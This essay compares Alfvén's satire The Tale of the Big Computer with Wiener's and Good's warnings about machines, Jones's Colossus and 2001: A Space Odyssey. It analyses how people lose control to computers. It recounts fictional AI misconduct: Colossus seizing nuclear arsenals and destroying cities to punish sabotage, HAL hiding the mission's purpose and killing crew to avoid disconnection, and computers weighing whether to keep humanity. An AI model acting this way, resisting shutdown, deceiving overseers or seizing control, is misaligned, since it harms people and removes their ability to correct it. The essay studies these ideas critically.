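# Hannes Alfvén's The Tale of the Big Computer (1966) compared with the machine warnings of Wiener, Good, Colossus and 2001

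## What happens in Alfvén's book?

Hannes Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) is a short satirical novel written as a history from the far future. It recounts how computers took over society's work one function at a time until they no longer needed people, and it ends before the computers have decided whether to keep any. Four other works from the same period deal with supersession, meaning that machines replace humans in running society, whether or not humans survive. They are *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good on machines that design better machines, D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), and *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

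### Origin and publication

Alfvén (1908–1995) was a professor of plasma physics at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1970. He had never written science fiction before his daughter, the writer Inger Alfvén, gave him the idea for the book. Anna Lundh tells the story in *The Tale of the Big Computer*, a Triple Canopy essay about the book and an abandoned opera based on it. Inger's five-year-old son, Gabriel, was tired of Winnie the Pooh, so she asked her father to write him a fairy tale. The first draft failed. In it, two male engineers and a woman with red lips and no stated profession discussed the future of society in flat, scientific dialogue. Inger told her father to find another angle. He decided to tell the future as if looking back on it, a device he remembered from an old and unsuccessful German novel, and finished the book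 in a few summer months.

Bonniers published the book late in 1966 as *Sagan om den stora datamaskinen*, under the pseudonym "Olof Johannesson". Alfvén disliked the way writers such as Orwell and Huxley moved between science and science fiction, and the pseudonym kept his novel separate from his physics. Critics suspected a false name at once (one suggested that a computer laboratory had generated the author), and his real name was public within weeks. It appeared on a Swedish edition of 1986, according to KTH's *Nobel laureate Alfvén's visionary portrayal of computers in the distant future* (2022). Naomi Walford's English translation came out in 1968, as *The Great Computer* in London and *The Tale of the Big Computer* in New York. A paperback called *The End of Man?* followed in 1969, according to the entry *Johannesson, Olof* in the SF Encyclopedia. Walford's chapter headings, among them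 "Health Factories" and "Society Ceases to Function", keep the style of a school textbook.

### Handing over the work

The narrator is a historian who divides the past into a pre-computer age and a symbiotic age, in which humans and computers depend on each other. He or she believes that another age is about to begin, and treats everything before the first computer as preparation for it. In "The Origin of Life" the narrator repeats the poets' view that nature first tried to produce computers directly from minerals, found this too hard, and took a long detour through living things. The calendar starts from the first computer's first signal, so B.C. stands for Before Computer and A.D. for After Data.

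Computers in the book first outperform people at arithmetic. A hundred accountants with calculating machines race a single computer, which prints the answer before they are halfway through. The accountants eventually finish with a wrong answer. Computers then correct old mathematical tables, translate crudely, and win at chess against the people who coded the rules for them. Mathematicians still have to formulate the problems, but they now wait in line for machine time.

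The decisive steps come in "Automation by the Computer". Computers move into bookkeeping, stock control and the running of factories. No one ends up unemployed, because factory hands retrain as maintenance men and clerks as programmers. The managing director, who used to guess, can now ask a computer what each course of action would earn. If three courses would lead to a loss, a slight gain and a large profit, the manager's job is to pick the largest figure, and the manager has to trust the figures because the calculation is too complex to check. Managers away on holiday or on business leave the choice to the computer, which makes it in under a microsecond and carries it out. Computers then take over the work of keeping up with new machinery and changing prices. Once they do the buying, they must also do the selling ("Only a computer could out-talk a computer"). In time they also draw up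 the proposals they choose from, while the board members keep the business trips.

Then the teletotal arrives, combining telephone, radio and three-dimensional television. People work, shop and study from home, and the big cities empty. Universities and schools close. Since anyone can call up any fact from a central library, pupils no longer need to learn any, and educational reform leads to the "nullity school" and the end of compulsory schooling. The narrator welcomes this as a victory over intellectual snobbery. The drawback appears only when the library loses its electricity.

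In the courts, a computer takes in the evidence and issues a sentence card about a second later. Anyone it convicts may appeal by pointing out an error in the trial's punched tape, which is at least a mile long. Lawyers disappear, and the law can become intricate without limit because no person has to understand it.

Law enforcement depends on the minitotal, a miniature teletotal that everyone must wear on the wrist. An alarm sounds if a wearer tries to take it off, and the radio network can locate each wearer. The minitotal also administers psychological tests at intervals through the year. If the results indicate a high risk of crime, the authorities intern the person before any offence and give treatment and daily tests until the danger has passed. According to the narrator, internment does not commit the suspect in any way. The narrator concedes that a despot could have used the minitotal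 for terrible oppression, but sees no such risk here because a perfect democracy introduced it. Offences in any one category fall, but the number of categories grows so fast that total crime rises and the courts need larger computers.

Hospitals become "health factories", where patients ride a conveyor belt past computer-guided needles and scalpels. A second belt carries those who die through an automatic autopsy to a crematorium in the same building, while a loudspeaker plays psalms to the relatives. The narrator calls the dead waste products, which no manufacturing process can avoid, and mentions that the belt later ran faster. Ilshammar (2007), in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, a study of the Swedish computer debate, calls the book a dark satire. The label fits this chapter because nearly all the horror comes from how pleased the narrator is.

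In "The New Constitution" the government abolishes itself by accident. Technicians propose a computer, connected to the machines of parliament and the civil service, to reorganise the administration. The ministers have been too busy staying in power to follow technical developments, so they cannot see from the wiring diagram that the machine will replace them, and they approve it. By the time they discover what they have done it is too late, because none of them knows how to program a computer. Out of respect for tradition the new machine gets a gilt frame, a crown and the inscription "H. M. Government Machine", and the ministers may sign their names once on every mile of its tape. Its functions later move to other computers, and tourists visit the shell.

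Parliament survives by expanding until every citizen is a member. The teletotal broadcasts debates on many channels at once, and a bell wakes everyone to vote. Most people cannot follow the bills, so a rule lists the measure that the computers rate best as Proposal No. 1. An inventor then supplies the automatic voter, an attachment that votes for Proposal No. 1 and against everything else. Anyone may switch it off without penalty. The narrator regards this "Complete Freedom Democracy" as the finest form of society ever.

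People in these chapters usually keep the formal right to decide or object, and the computers never seize anything. The manager may overrule the profit forecast, the convict may search the tape, and the voter may back No. 2. But they can no longer use these rights, because they would have to check a calculation that no human can follow. The ministers are the only group who try to take their power back, and they fail for the same reason.

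With governments gone everywhere, war ends too. Computers forecast how conflicts would turn out and find compromises, and the links between the computers grow into a worldwide administrative network. Surgeons begin to implant the neurototal, a pea-sized unit that connects a person's nerves to the network, but not everyone has one yet when the network fails.

### The Sociological Complexity Theorem

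The narrator justifies the transfer with a fictional mathematical theorem. The Sociological Complexity Theorem states that organising a changing society is too complex for a human brain, or for many brains working together. Alfvén introduces it early, in "Pre-Computer Man", using the example of weather forecasting. Before computers, meteorologists had the right equations for a three-day forecast, but solving them took more than three days, so the forecast was finished too late to predict the weather.

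Society poses the same difficulty over a longer period. People need time to study their community, work out measures and put them into effect. In a static community they can take as long as they need to reach a decent arrangement by trial and error, but if technology keeps changing the community, their measures are out of date when they take effect and usually add to the confusion. The narrator says governments take five years to notice a change and another five to act, so official measures come about ten years late. Adding people does not help. Many brains could in principle work fast enough, but they would have to communicate by speech and writing, which are slow, and organisations become less effective as they grow.

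The narrator declares the proof mathematically cogent but omits it as beyond the scope of the book. The remaining argument, about delay, is reasonable but has a weak point. Even if it establishes that people are too slow, it leaves open whether a society run by computers would be any more stable. It also treats the speed of change as a fact of nature, although in the story the computers cause much of it. Once they initiate the proposals in industry, managers' ideas no longer limit the pace, and society develops faster still after the government disappears. Each transfer of control to the computers therefore leaves people further behind and makes the next transfer look more necessary.

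### The Great Disaster

One day the teletotal goes dead. It comes back, reports some faults, shows confused pictures and goes dead again. People order food and receive the usual acknowledgement, but no food. Then the light and heating fail at almost the same moment all over the world. For a day or two neighbours joke about it.

"Society Ceases to Function" gives the book's most concrete account of why such a system is hard to restart. The factories are intact and the power stations can deliver current, but the computers that control them have no electricity, and without computers nobody can see enough of the situation to know which machine to start first. Engineers disconnect the automatic controls and get some generators and factories going. The factories soon stop because they need raw materials from other factories, and then the power stations stop because they lack spare parts. Farming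 has largely vanished, since food was made in factories. The knowledge people now need is in the dead memory units, and people plunder museums for axes, including flint ones. In less than a year, hunger and privation kill most of the population, with the heaviest losses in cold countries. The only space colony to survive is the base on Mars, which has just received about two years' supplies.

The survivors rebuild slowly from museum pieces and rubbish dumps, and eventually get computers working again. They then try to find out what went wrong. "Causes of Catastrophe" sets out several theories, two of them technical. In one, a central computer sent a faulty control signal that cut off its own power, so it could not send a correction and the disturbance spread. In the other, the central computers responded to a small fault by requisitioning other machines to analyse it, as they normally did,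 but mistakenly took the ones running the power supply.

Two further theories attribute the collapse to the people who ran the system. By the time it happened, the department of reorganisation had "organized out" workers, clerks, intellectuals, managers and governments, and had no one left to abolish except its own members. Alfvén compares them to castaways who have run out of food and know that somebody must begin the cannibalism. According to the first theory, rival factions fought for control of the central computers by sending hostile signals through the network, in a war that may have lasted less than a second. The second rests on Parkinson's Law, the half-joking thesis that government departments grow whether or not they have work to do. It holds that a bureaucracy that expands until every citizen belongs to it must stop functioning, whatever the immediate trigger. Its believers call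 the event "the bureaucratic disaster".

None of the four theories is ever proved, and the narrator says so twice. The survivors nevertheless act on the ones that blame people. They conclude that people must have no part in the functions on which society depends, because people panic and want power. The narrator also grows more certain as the book goes on, though no new evidence appears. In "PSC Circuits" the exclusion of humans has become an axiom "since the bureaucratic catastrophe", and in the last chapter the narrator states that human lust for power and moral failings caused the disaster. Even the SF Encyclopedia's plot summary gives human intervention as the cause. The technical theories would have supported a different lesson, that a single centralised network is dangerous whoever runs it, and the narrator admits in passing that the network's stability was a very difficult theoretical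 problem.

### Computers without people

The new society has few people and many computers, and too few technicians to maintain them. Engineers therefore automate the maintenance, which proves easier than expected. They learn from the records that someone had proposed this long before the disaster, and that bureaucrats had apparently blocked it to keep control of the machines. The discovery settles the case for automating maintenance, and the narrator observes that "computers never panic".

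Building computers still requires engineers, who might also panic or go on strike. The supercomputer solves this problem. It consists of about a hundred advanced computers linked together, and it can produce new computers without human help. It controls the supply chain from the mines onwards. When it has made a hundred machines, it links them into another supercomputer, which can do the same. The narrator compares this event to the origin of life. It also ends the symbiosis, since computers no longer depend on humans, though humans still depend on them.

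The supercomputer also passes humans in intelligence, which the book measures by the coefficient of combination, a successor to the intelligence quotient that applies to animals, people and machines. The coefficient roughly reflects how many combinations a brain or computer can make of the signals it receives, how well it matches them with its memory, and how far it turns them into action, including action that no outside signal has prompted. The first computers were fast at arithmetic but scored well below a dog. The latest single machine scores above a dog but below a human.

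Engineers have meanwhile built computers with copies of the brain's "psychocyclic" (PSC) circuits, which seem to underlie judgement and initiative. A machine with many of them may drop a calculation halfway or begin one that nobody asked for. This suits computers that write poetry, but those that handle important organisational work should have no PSC circuits, because the circuits make them less reliable.

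"Computers and Men" adds a moral argument to the argument from capacity. The narrator explains that the brain evolved as a weapon, and that people who gained power used it to get more. Computers, by his account, began as problem-solvers and never acquired a desire for power, because they need only current and maintenance and have always had both. The theorem had shown at most that people needed help, so the narrator needs this further claim about character to justify excluding them.

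### Whether society can afford mankind

By the last chapter people "live like parasites on the data machines". Huge factories run solely to keep them in comfort, and computers could easily do whatever work people still have. Many supercomputers now spend most of their time working out what to do with people, and may reach a conclusion within microseconds or not for years. The narrator expects the computers at least to reduce the human population, and wonders only how fast they will do it and how large a colony they might keep.

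Alfvén has the narrator weigh the case for keeping some people as an official would in a memorandum. One argument is tradition. When the internal-combustion engine made horses unnecessary, humans cut their number to a fraction but did not let them die out, and the narrator is sure that computers will show as much consideration. The comparison is meant to reassure, but it implies the removal of nearly everyone. People might also serve as insurance, because they rebuilt civilisation after the Great Disaster while the computers stood helpless. They might be a security risk, but the narrator considers it a small one because they think too slowly to organise a revolt, production would stop automatically if they tried, and they are deeply grateful. The last consideration is cost. The narrator holds that wealth is no excuse for waste, so one must ask "whether our society can afford mankind". The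 narrator trusts the authorities to calculate the answer carefully, and ends, "We shall all live happily ever after."

It is unclear whether the narrator, who writes as "we", is a computer or a human. Lundh, in Triple Canopy, takes the ending as proof that the narrator is a computer, and a 2024 proposal for a new English edition on the funding site Manifund also treats the narrator as one. The SF Encyclopedia attributes the history to a computer "or perhaps" a human. Much in the text suggests a computer. The narrator can ask what mankind costs "our society" as though mankind were outside it, and avoids saying that anyone constructed the first computer, since that would offend those who prefer to speak of its birth. Alfvén seems to have leaned towards this reading soon afterwards, since the opera outline he and Inger drafted gives Olof Johannesson a synthetic voice. Yet the narrator also calls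 computers "they", doesn't know what the supercomputers will decide, and remembers sightseeing in the ruined cities along with "all of us". An ordinary computer might write like that, and so might a human who had accepted every step of the argument. In "PSC Circuits", the narrator mentions that it had become difficult to tell whether a person or a computer had written a historical thesis.

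## How do Wiener's and Good's warnings differ from Alfvén's?

Wiener and Good presented their warnings as arguments about machines that engineers had already built or might soon build. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War and helped run some of the first electronic computers. Both expected machines to outdo their makers, Wiener in particular tasks and Good in every kind of thinking. In Alfvén's book, people hand over most of society to computers that outdo them only in particular tasks.

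### Learning and copying

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener's main example of learning is a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A simple game-playing machine scores every legal move and picks the highest. It calculates the score by multiplying each feature of the position, such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, by a weight and adding the results. Wiener imagines weights of 9, 4 and 4, which might equally have been 10, 3 and 2. The machine might have to choose between gaining one unit of command and gaining one unit of mobility while capturing two pieces. Weights of 9, 4 and 4 favour the capture by 12 points to 9, while 10, 3 and 2 favour command by 10 to 7.

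If the machine's weights never change, a trick that beats it once will always beat it. A learning machine records its games. After each batch, it evaluates its weights and shifts them towards those that score positions common in won games highly. Its opponent's play therefore helps to shape it, and old tricks may stop working.

After about a day of this, Samuel's program beat him fairly consistently for a time. Wiener concedes that Samuel was no expert, and that he beat the program again after some instruction and practice. Still, although Samuel had written the rules, he could not foresee how the program would play. If he could have, he would have won easily. In Alfvén's tale the same thing happens routinely, and the defeated mathematicians accept it good-naturedly and give the computers nicknames. Wiener was less relaxed, because the same method works wherever success can be clearly measured.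 He suspected that the United States and Russia were considering learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

Wiener also argues that machines can reproduce. He defines a machine as a device that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and he counts anything that responds to every signal as the original does as a copy, whatever it looks like. To copy an unknown machine M, he feeds it random electrical noise, which over time comes close to every possible signal. The same noise goes into a set of standard devices, W₁, W₂ and so on, whose weighted sums can approximate any such machine:

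M ≈ a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + a₃W₃ + …

Wiener chooses the standard devices so that, averaged over the noise, the product of two different devices' outputs is zero and the square of any one output is one. Multiplying M's output by W₂'s and averaging over time therefore leaves only a₂. The apparatus can set its own dials to the values it finds, and the standard devices together then behave like M. Later copies inherit small copying errors, so natural selection could act on them.

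Wiener offers this as proof that a machine can copy itself. His method transfers a machine's behaviour to parts that somebody has already made, and it does not make the copy cleverer. Alfvén's supercomputer runs the whole supply chain, from the mines to the finished computer, and so replaces the workers who make the parts in Wiener's method.

### The monkey's paw and the gadget worshiper

A learning machine pursues whatever measure of success its owner gives it. Wiener explains the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200. A man from their son's factory then comes to tell them that their son has died in an accident there and that the company is offering them £200. Wiener writes that such magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Similarly, a machine that plays a war game to win will pursue victory even if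 its own side is exterminated, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. Wiener had already made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* quotes his warning about "a nominal victory on points" that sacrifices national survival.

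Wiener's remedy is to keep people inside the process. Someone pursuing a goal can normally check progress against what they intended and turn back, but not if nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished. Wiener would hate to ride in a self-steering car on its first trial without a handle for taking over. He wants human experts to choose among a translating machine's alternatives, and doctors to complete a diagnosis that a machine has helped with. He warns that a medical machine working alone would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths". Alfvén's health factories are machines of this kind. Wiener accepts fail-safe devices against dangers that engineers already understand, but thinks they are of little use against a danger nobody has recognised.

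In Alfvén's society people can still intervene, but they cannot tell when they should. This is a problem for Wiener's remedy, which needs critics who understand the machines' work well enough to judge it. Wiener sees part of this problem when he asks what happens if we put questions to a machine without fully understanding how it will answer them. But he mostly assumes there will still be experts to consult, whereas Alfvén's society has closed its schools and dismissed its doctors.

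Wiener's monkey's paw, which grants wishes too literally, fits the end of Alfvén's book better than the middle. In the middle, the manager who asks for profit gets it as intended. The trouble comes when the narrator judges humanity itself by its efficiency, because nobody who asked for an efficient society had specified that it must include people.

Wiener also describes the gadget worshiper, the sort of person who would hand over too much to machines. This person is impatient with human beings because they are undependable and unpredictable, and is delighted to find a subordinate that never talks back. Wiener suspects that gadget worshipers also want to shift responsibility for dangerous decisions elsewhere. He compares this to castaways drawing lots to decide whom to eat, and to loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks. He finds gadget worshipers under both capitalism and communism,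 and calls their misuse of great powers a modern form of sorcery.

Alfvén's managers are less sinister than the people Wiener describes, who love power, since they mostly want to go on holiday. His narrator comes closer to Wiener's type. He is glad to be rid of doctors and teachers, who were "awkward and quarrelsome and difficult to organize", and approves of excluding people because they panic. But what Wiener treats as a vice has become ordinary good sense in Alfvén's future, and nobody in particular is to blame for it. Wiener came nearer to this view in the *U.S. News & World Report* interview "Machines Smarter Than Men?". Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was a definite danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". In *God and Golem, Inc.* he insists that automation will demand more thought from people and will not provide a "comfortable hammock"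 of the kind Alfvén's citizens have accepted.

### The governing machine

Wiener had already discussed government by computer in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which quotes at length from a 1948 review in *Le Monde* of his first book on cybernetics. The reviewer, a Dominican friar named Dominique Dubarle, imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information about the economy and public opinion and treat government as a game in the mathematical sense. The state would be the best-informed player and could beat any other by offering it a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. Dubarle thought the machine was still some way off, because it would have to process too much information and because predictions about society were too unstable.

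Wiener replied that such a machine was much too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He worried that one group of people would use it to dominate the rest. He also feared that, even without the machine, politicians might govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them.

Nobody rules through Alfvén's Government Machine in this way. The technicians who propose it do not go on to rule, and it defeats only the ministers. The narrator justifies it on the grounds that computers are good at finding compromises that every social group will accept, which is almost the opposite of Dubarle's state beating all the other players. Wiener's danger does have a minor place in the book, in the narrator's remark about despots and in the theory that rival factions caused the Great Disaster. Dubarle thought society was still too complex for a machine to govern,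 whereas under Alfvén's Sociological Complexity Theorem it is too complex for people to govern.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener's *Science* article in the same journal on 16 September 1960. He says that a machine is no genie and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel thinks anyone who disagrees believes either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. He does not seem to have changed his mind about the article. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praises another of Wiener's papers as "level-headed" and contrasts it with the 1960 article.

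Samuel's reply works against the idea of a machine that rebels, but Wiener's war machine does not rebel. Its goal is to win, and sacrificing its own side is the kind of subsidiary intention that Samuel allows for. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener grants that the designer has, in one sense, built in everything the machine does. But he denies that the designer must therefore have foreseen it, citing Samuel's defeat by his own checkers program.

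Most of Alfvén's story doesn't require machines to have a will either. His narrator even agrees with Samuel about the early computers. Some people claimed that these calculated correctly only for mathematicians they liked, but the narrator says the machines were too elementary to have feelings. The intentions of managers and ministers are enough to put computers in charge. Alfvén removes the programmer who understands the instructions and can change them. His ministers cannot program, and in business the computers eventually draw up the proposals themselves.

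Samuel's objection is stronger against the last chapters. In those chapters, a machine with enough brain-like PSC circuits may begin a calculation that nobody requested, and the supercomputers consider what to do with humanity. Yet even this behavior might follow from an old instruction to avoid waste.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), contains the best-known version of the argument that machines will outthink people. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and these could design better ones still. Good calls the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human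 intelligence far behind. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people would not need to invent anything else.

Good adds that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes with the rest of the paragraph. The documentary maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote Good usually leave this out, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops just before it. The condition is hard to meet because people could rely on the machine's advice about control only if they already trusted it, so they would need some control over it before they asked.

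By Good's definition, the first ultraintelligent machine could improve on human designs, but the definition does not guarantee that improvements will keep coming quickly. That would require each gain in design ability to outpace the growing difficulty of the next step, and somebody or something would have to build and test the designs. Good gave a separate reason for expecting the first machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost.

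Good did not want to prevent the intelligence explosion. He opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which Barrat connects with the nuclear arms race, war and pollution. Good expected the machines to cause social problems, but thought they might solve those as well as the ones "created by microbes and men". In a 1962 chapter he had named two problems that machines would cause: overpopulation, once they had eliminated disease, and unemployment, once they had designed efficient robots. Machines would have to give useful political and economic advice to compensate for these effects. Alfvén's computers similarly speed up society and so make people less able to run it, but Alfvén also shows what happens to people when machines take over the job of managing the problems they cause.

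Good also thought it more probable than not that engineers would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They did not. In 1998 he wrote a biographical note, in the third person, to accompany an award from the IEEE Computer Society. In it he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his paper should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings. Barrat quotes the note from a copy he obtained from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton.

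The evidence for the reversal is this one document, but the words are Good's own and leave little doubt. The change was smaller than Barrat suggests. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) had already said that an "explosion" of machine design might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought then that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

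### Handing over to less intelligent machines

In Good's argument, control is at risk once machines outthink people. In Alfvén's book, machines reach that point late. When computers take over the offices, the courts and the government, any single computer still ranks below the human brain on the coefficient of combination. To take over a job, a computer only has to be better at it, or seem better to people who cannot check. The worldwide network may have surpassed a human before the Great Disaster, since about a hundred linked computers do so later, but the managers and ministers had given up their decisions before the network existed.

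The contrast is less neat in Good's 1959 lecture, which also describes a handover. People pass all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. But they do so because machines have become good enough to design better machines. In Alfvén's book, people hand over first and leave the design of computers to human engineers for a long time. They later let machines build machines because engineers might panic or go on strike, not for the sake of speed.

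For nearly the whole book, Alfvén's computers would also meet Good's condition that machines be docile, since they have no desire for power. People still lose their place, because they no longer know what orders to give. The aim of serving human beings doesn't protect them either. The factories serve people lavishly, and the expense leads the narrator to ask whether society can afford human beings.

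In his Manifund proposal for a new edition, Johan Fredrikzon, a historian of ideas at KTH, nevertheless describes the book as a "creeping, subtle" version of Good's intelligence explosion. The comparison has some basis. Alfvén's computers improve from one generation to the next, and their proposals speed up the rest of society. The supercomputers could also multiply very fast. If each one built another of the same size, their number would double every round.

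Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines getting better at designing their successors, which doubling the number of supercomputers does not achieve. For most of Alfvén's book, the feedback instead runs through people, who understand less of society each time they transfer work to computers and so hand over more. This could continue even if computers stopped getting more intelligent, as long as they kept taking on new work. "Creeping" describes well how people in the book lose control, but "intelligence explosion" suggests a cause that matters only near the end, if at all.

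### Had Alfvén read them?

Alfvén could have read both Wiener's and Good's works, which were in print before his own book came out late in 1966. Wiener drew on lectures he had given at Yale in January 1962 and at a seminar near Paris that summer, and dated his preface 30 August 1963. Good based his paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964.

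No evidence has come to light that Alfvén drew on Wiener or Good. Fredrikzon points out that Alfvén's book appeared only a few years after Good's talk in Los Angeles, but cites no letter or remark linking the two. Alfvén's book shares a few details with Wiener's, but they are weak evidence of influence. Both describe computers that beat their own programmers, but Alfvén could have got the idea from Samuel's checkers work, published in 1959. His machine also learns differently, by remembering positions that turned out badly, and doesn't adjust weights as Wiener's does. Both writers also mention castaways who must resort to cannibalism, but to make different points.

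## How do machines take control in Colossus and 2001?

D. F. Jones's *Colossus* appeared in the same year as Alfvén's book, and *2001: A Space Odyssey* followed in 1968. In both, a single computer with a name talks to people and kills when they try to stop it.

### Colossus

Jones's novel takes place in the 1990s in the United States of North America. Charles Forbin has finished building Colossus, a computer that will control the country's nuclear missiles from inside the Rocky Mountains. Forbin has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President has none and is glad to be rid of the burden. He tells the world that a machine has been responsible for the country's defence since eight o'clock that morning. His government expects a logical computer without emotions to make everyone safer. Once it is running, "no human being can touch Colossus", as Kirkus Reviews quoted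 in its review of the American edition, and nobody can turn it off.

Colossus is sealed because if the Americans could switch it off, an enemy agent might be able to as well. One of the project's leading mathematicians is a Soviet spy. But the barrier also keeps out the people who built the machine.

Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, called Guardian, and asks for a direct link to it. Forbin had not expected such initiative, but he agrees because the request seems to fit the computer's defensive mission. Guardian asks its own makers for the same link. The two machines start with mathematics and are soon exchanging scientific theories beyond anything humans know, too fast for either side to monitor. The American and Soviet leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the link.

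Both computers demand it back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus launches a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian launches one at Texas, and neither will shoot down the other's until the link is working again. The leaders give in. The computers destroy the missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. (In the 1970 film the American missile hits its target, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus the Forbin Project*.)

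From then on the computers give the orders. They tap the hotline between Washington and Moscow, aim both arsenals at the rest of the world, and have Guardian's designer, Kupri, executed along with other scientists they consider redundant. Colossus watches Forbin through cameras and microphones and makes him its spokesman. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Forbin gets around the surveillance by telling Colossus, which does not understand sex, that humans need it regularly. Colossus then allows visits from his colleague Cleo Markham, who carries messages to the people trying to sabotage the computer.

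They plan to disable the warheads gradually during routine maintenance. By now Colossus has proclaimed its control of the world and ordered Forbin to build a still more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight. While it is explaining how it will improve humanity, news comes of a nuclear explosion at an American missile silo. Colossus has detected the tampering and set off the warhead. As further punishment, it destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. Forbin asks Colossus to kill him. It replies that in time he will come "to respect and love me", as other people will. "Never!" says Forbin, but the novel's last word is "Never?"

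### HAL in the film and the novel

Stanley Kubrick directed the film *2001* and wrote it with Arthur C. Clarke, whose novel came out a few months later. In the film, the computer HAL 9000 runs the spaceship Discovery, which is travelling to Jupiter with two astronauts awake, David Bowman and Frank Poole, and three in hibernation. HAL reports that a part in the antenna used to communicate with Earth is about to fail. The astronauts fetch the part and find nothing wrong with it, and a computer of the same model on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, a small craft for work outside the ship, to discuss disconnecting HAL where it can't hear them, but it reads their lips through the window.

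When Poole goes out to put the part back, HAL uses Poole's pod to cut off his air. Bowman takes another pod to recover him, and while Bowman is away, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleepers. When Bowman returns, HAL refuses to let him in: "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock without a helmet. He goes to HAL's memory room and pulls out the modules one by one, while HAL pleads with him, says it is afraid, and sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly.

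A recorded briefing then explains that the voyage was launched because an object buried on the Moon had sent a signal towards Jupiter. Only HAL had known this during the flight. Nobody in the film connects the secret with the killings, though a viewer could. The film also leaves open whether the false report was a mistake or HAL's first move against the crew.

Clarke's novel does connect HAL's orders to the killings. HAL's designers built it to report accurately, but the mission planners then ordered it to hide the voyage's purpose from Bowman and Poole, and the conflict makes it unreliable. HAL comes to treat its monitors on Earth as something like a conscience it can't obey, and it tries to break contact with them without admitting this to itself. When the astronauts talk of disconnecting it, HAL, which has never slept, takes this to mean death. It decides to kill the crew and follow its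 emergency orders to finish the mission alone. The deaths also differ a little from those in the film. HAL runs Poole down with the pod, and later opens the airlocks while Bowman is trying to wake the others.

HAL kills only people who threaten to disconnect it or might do so after waking up, so the violence is less random than Science Friday's *50 Years Ago* (2018) suggests when it describes HAL as having "gone on a killing spree". HAL is trying to complete a mission that humans gave it, on one ship, and has no plans for the rest of humanity. The first computer to contradict it is its own twin on Earth.

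### Good's and Minsky's advice

Kubrick consulted I. J. Good about computing and artificial intelligence for *2001* because of Good's writing on ultraintelligent machines, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. An essay reproduced by Longterm Wiki credits Good with creating HAL, probably with little involvement from Kubrick or Clarke. His consulting work is weak evidence for that claim. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, but HAL designs nothing, and its troubles come from having to keep a secret.

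The other adviser was Marvin Minsky, an artificial-intelligence researcher at MIT. In an interview recorded in 2011, Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky remembered that Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics. Kubrick eventually had artists draw the displays by hand, which Minsky thought was the right decision. At the studio, Kubrick also asked him whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky told him that their voices would probably be very good but that they wouldn't understand very well what they were saying.

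If Minsky remembered this advice correctly, Kubrick did not follow it closely, since HAL understands everything, including what people say behind glass. The journalist Jeremy Bernstein gave a more encouraging version while the film was still in production. In a passage that the blog Afflictor reprints, Kubrick asks Minsky whether the things he has planned for his computers are likely by 2001, and is pleased to learn that they are. Minsky gave his account more than forty years later, but the two accounts may concern different questions. Minsky also said that Kubrick told him next to nothing about the story, so his advice bears on what a computer might be able to do and hardly at all on why HAL kills.

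### Who gives up control, and to what

The President in *Colossus* hands over the missiles on a particular morning and for a stated reason. He somewhat resembles Wiener's gadget worshiper in his relief that the responsibility now lies elsewhere. The mission planners in *2001* likewise entrust the ship and its secret to HAL before departure. In both stories, identifiable people make the mistake at an identifiable time. Alfvén's managers, judges and voters give up their work gradually over many generations of computers, mostly for convenience, and only the ministers lose power all at once.

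The takeovers in Colossus and Alfvén's book differ more in speed than in the reasons people trust the machines. The government in Jones's novel trusts Colossus because it has no emotions, and the survivors of Alfvén's Great Disaster exclude people from important work because computers never panic. Both societies assume that a machine without human weaknesses will behave well. In Colossus this assumption fails at once, because the computer can threaten a city without feeling any emotion. Alfvén's narrator never has to face the question, having decided that computers lack the brain circuits for a lust for power.

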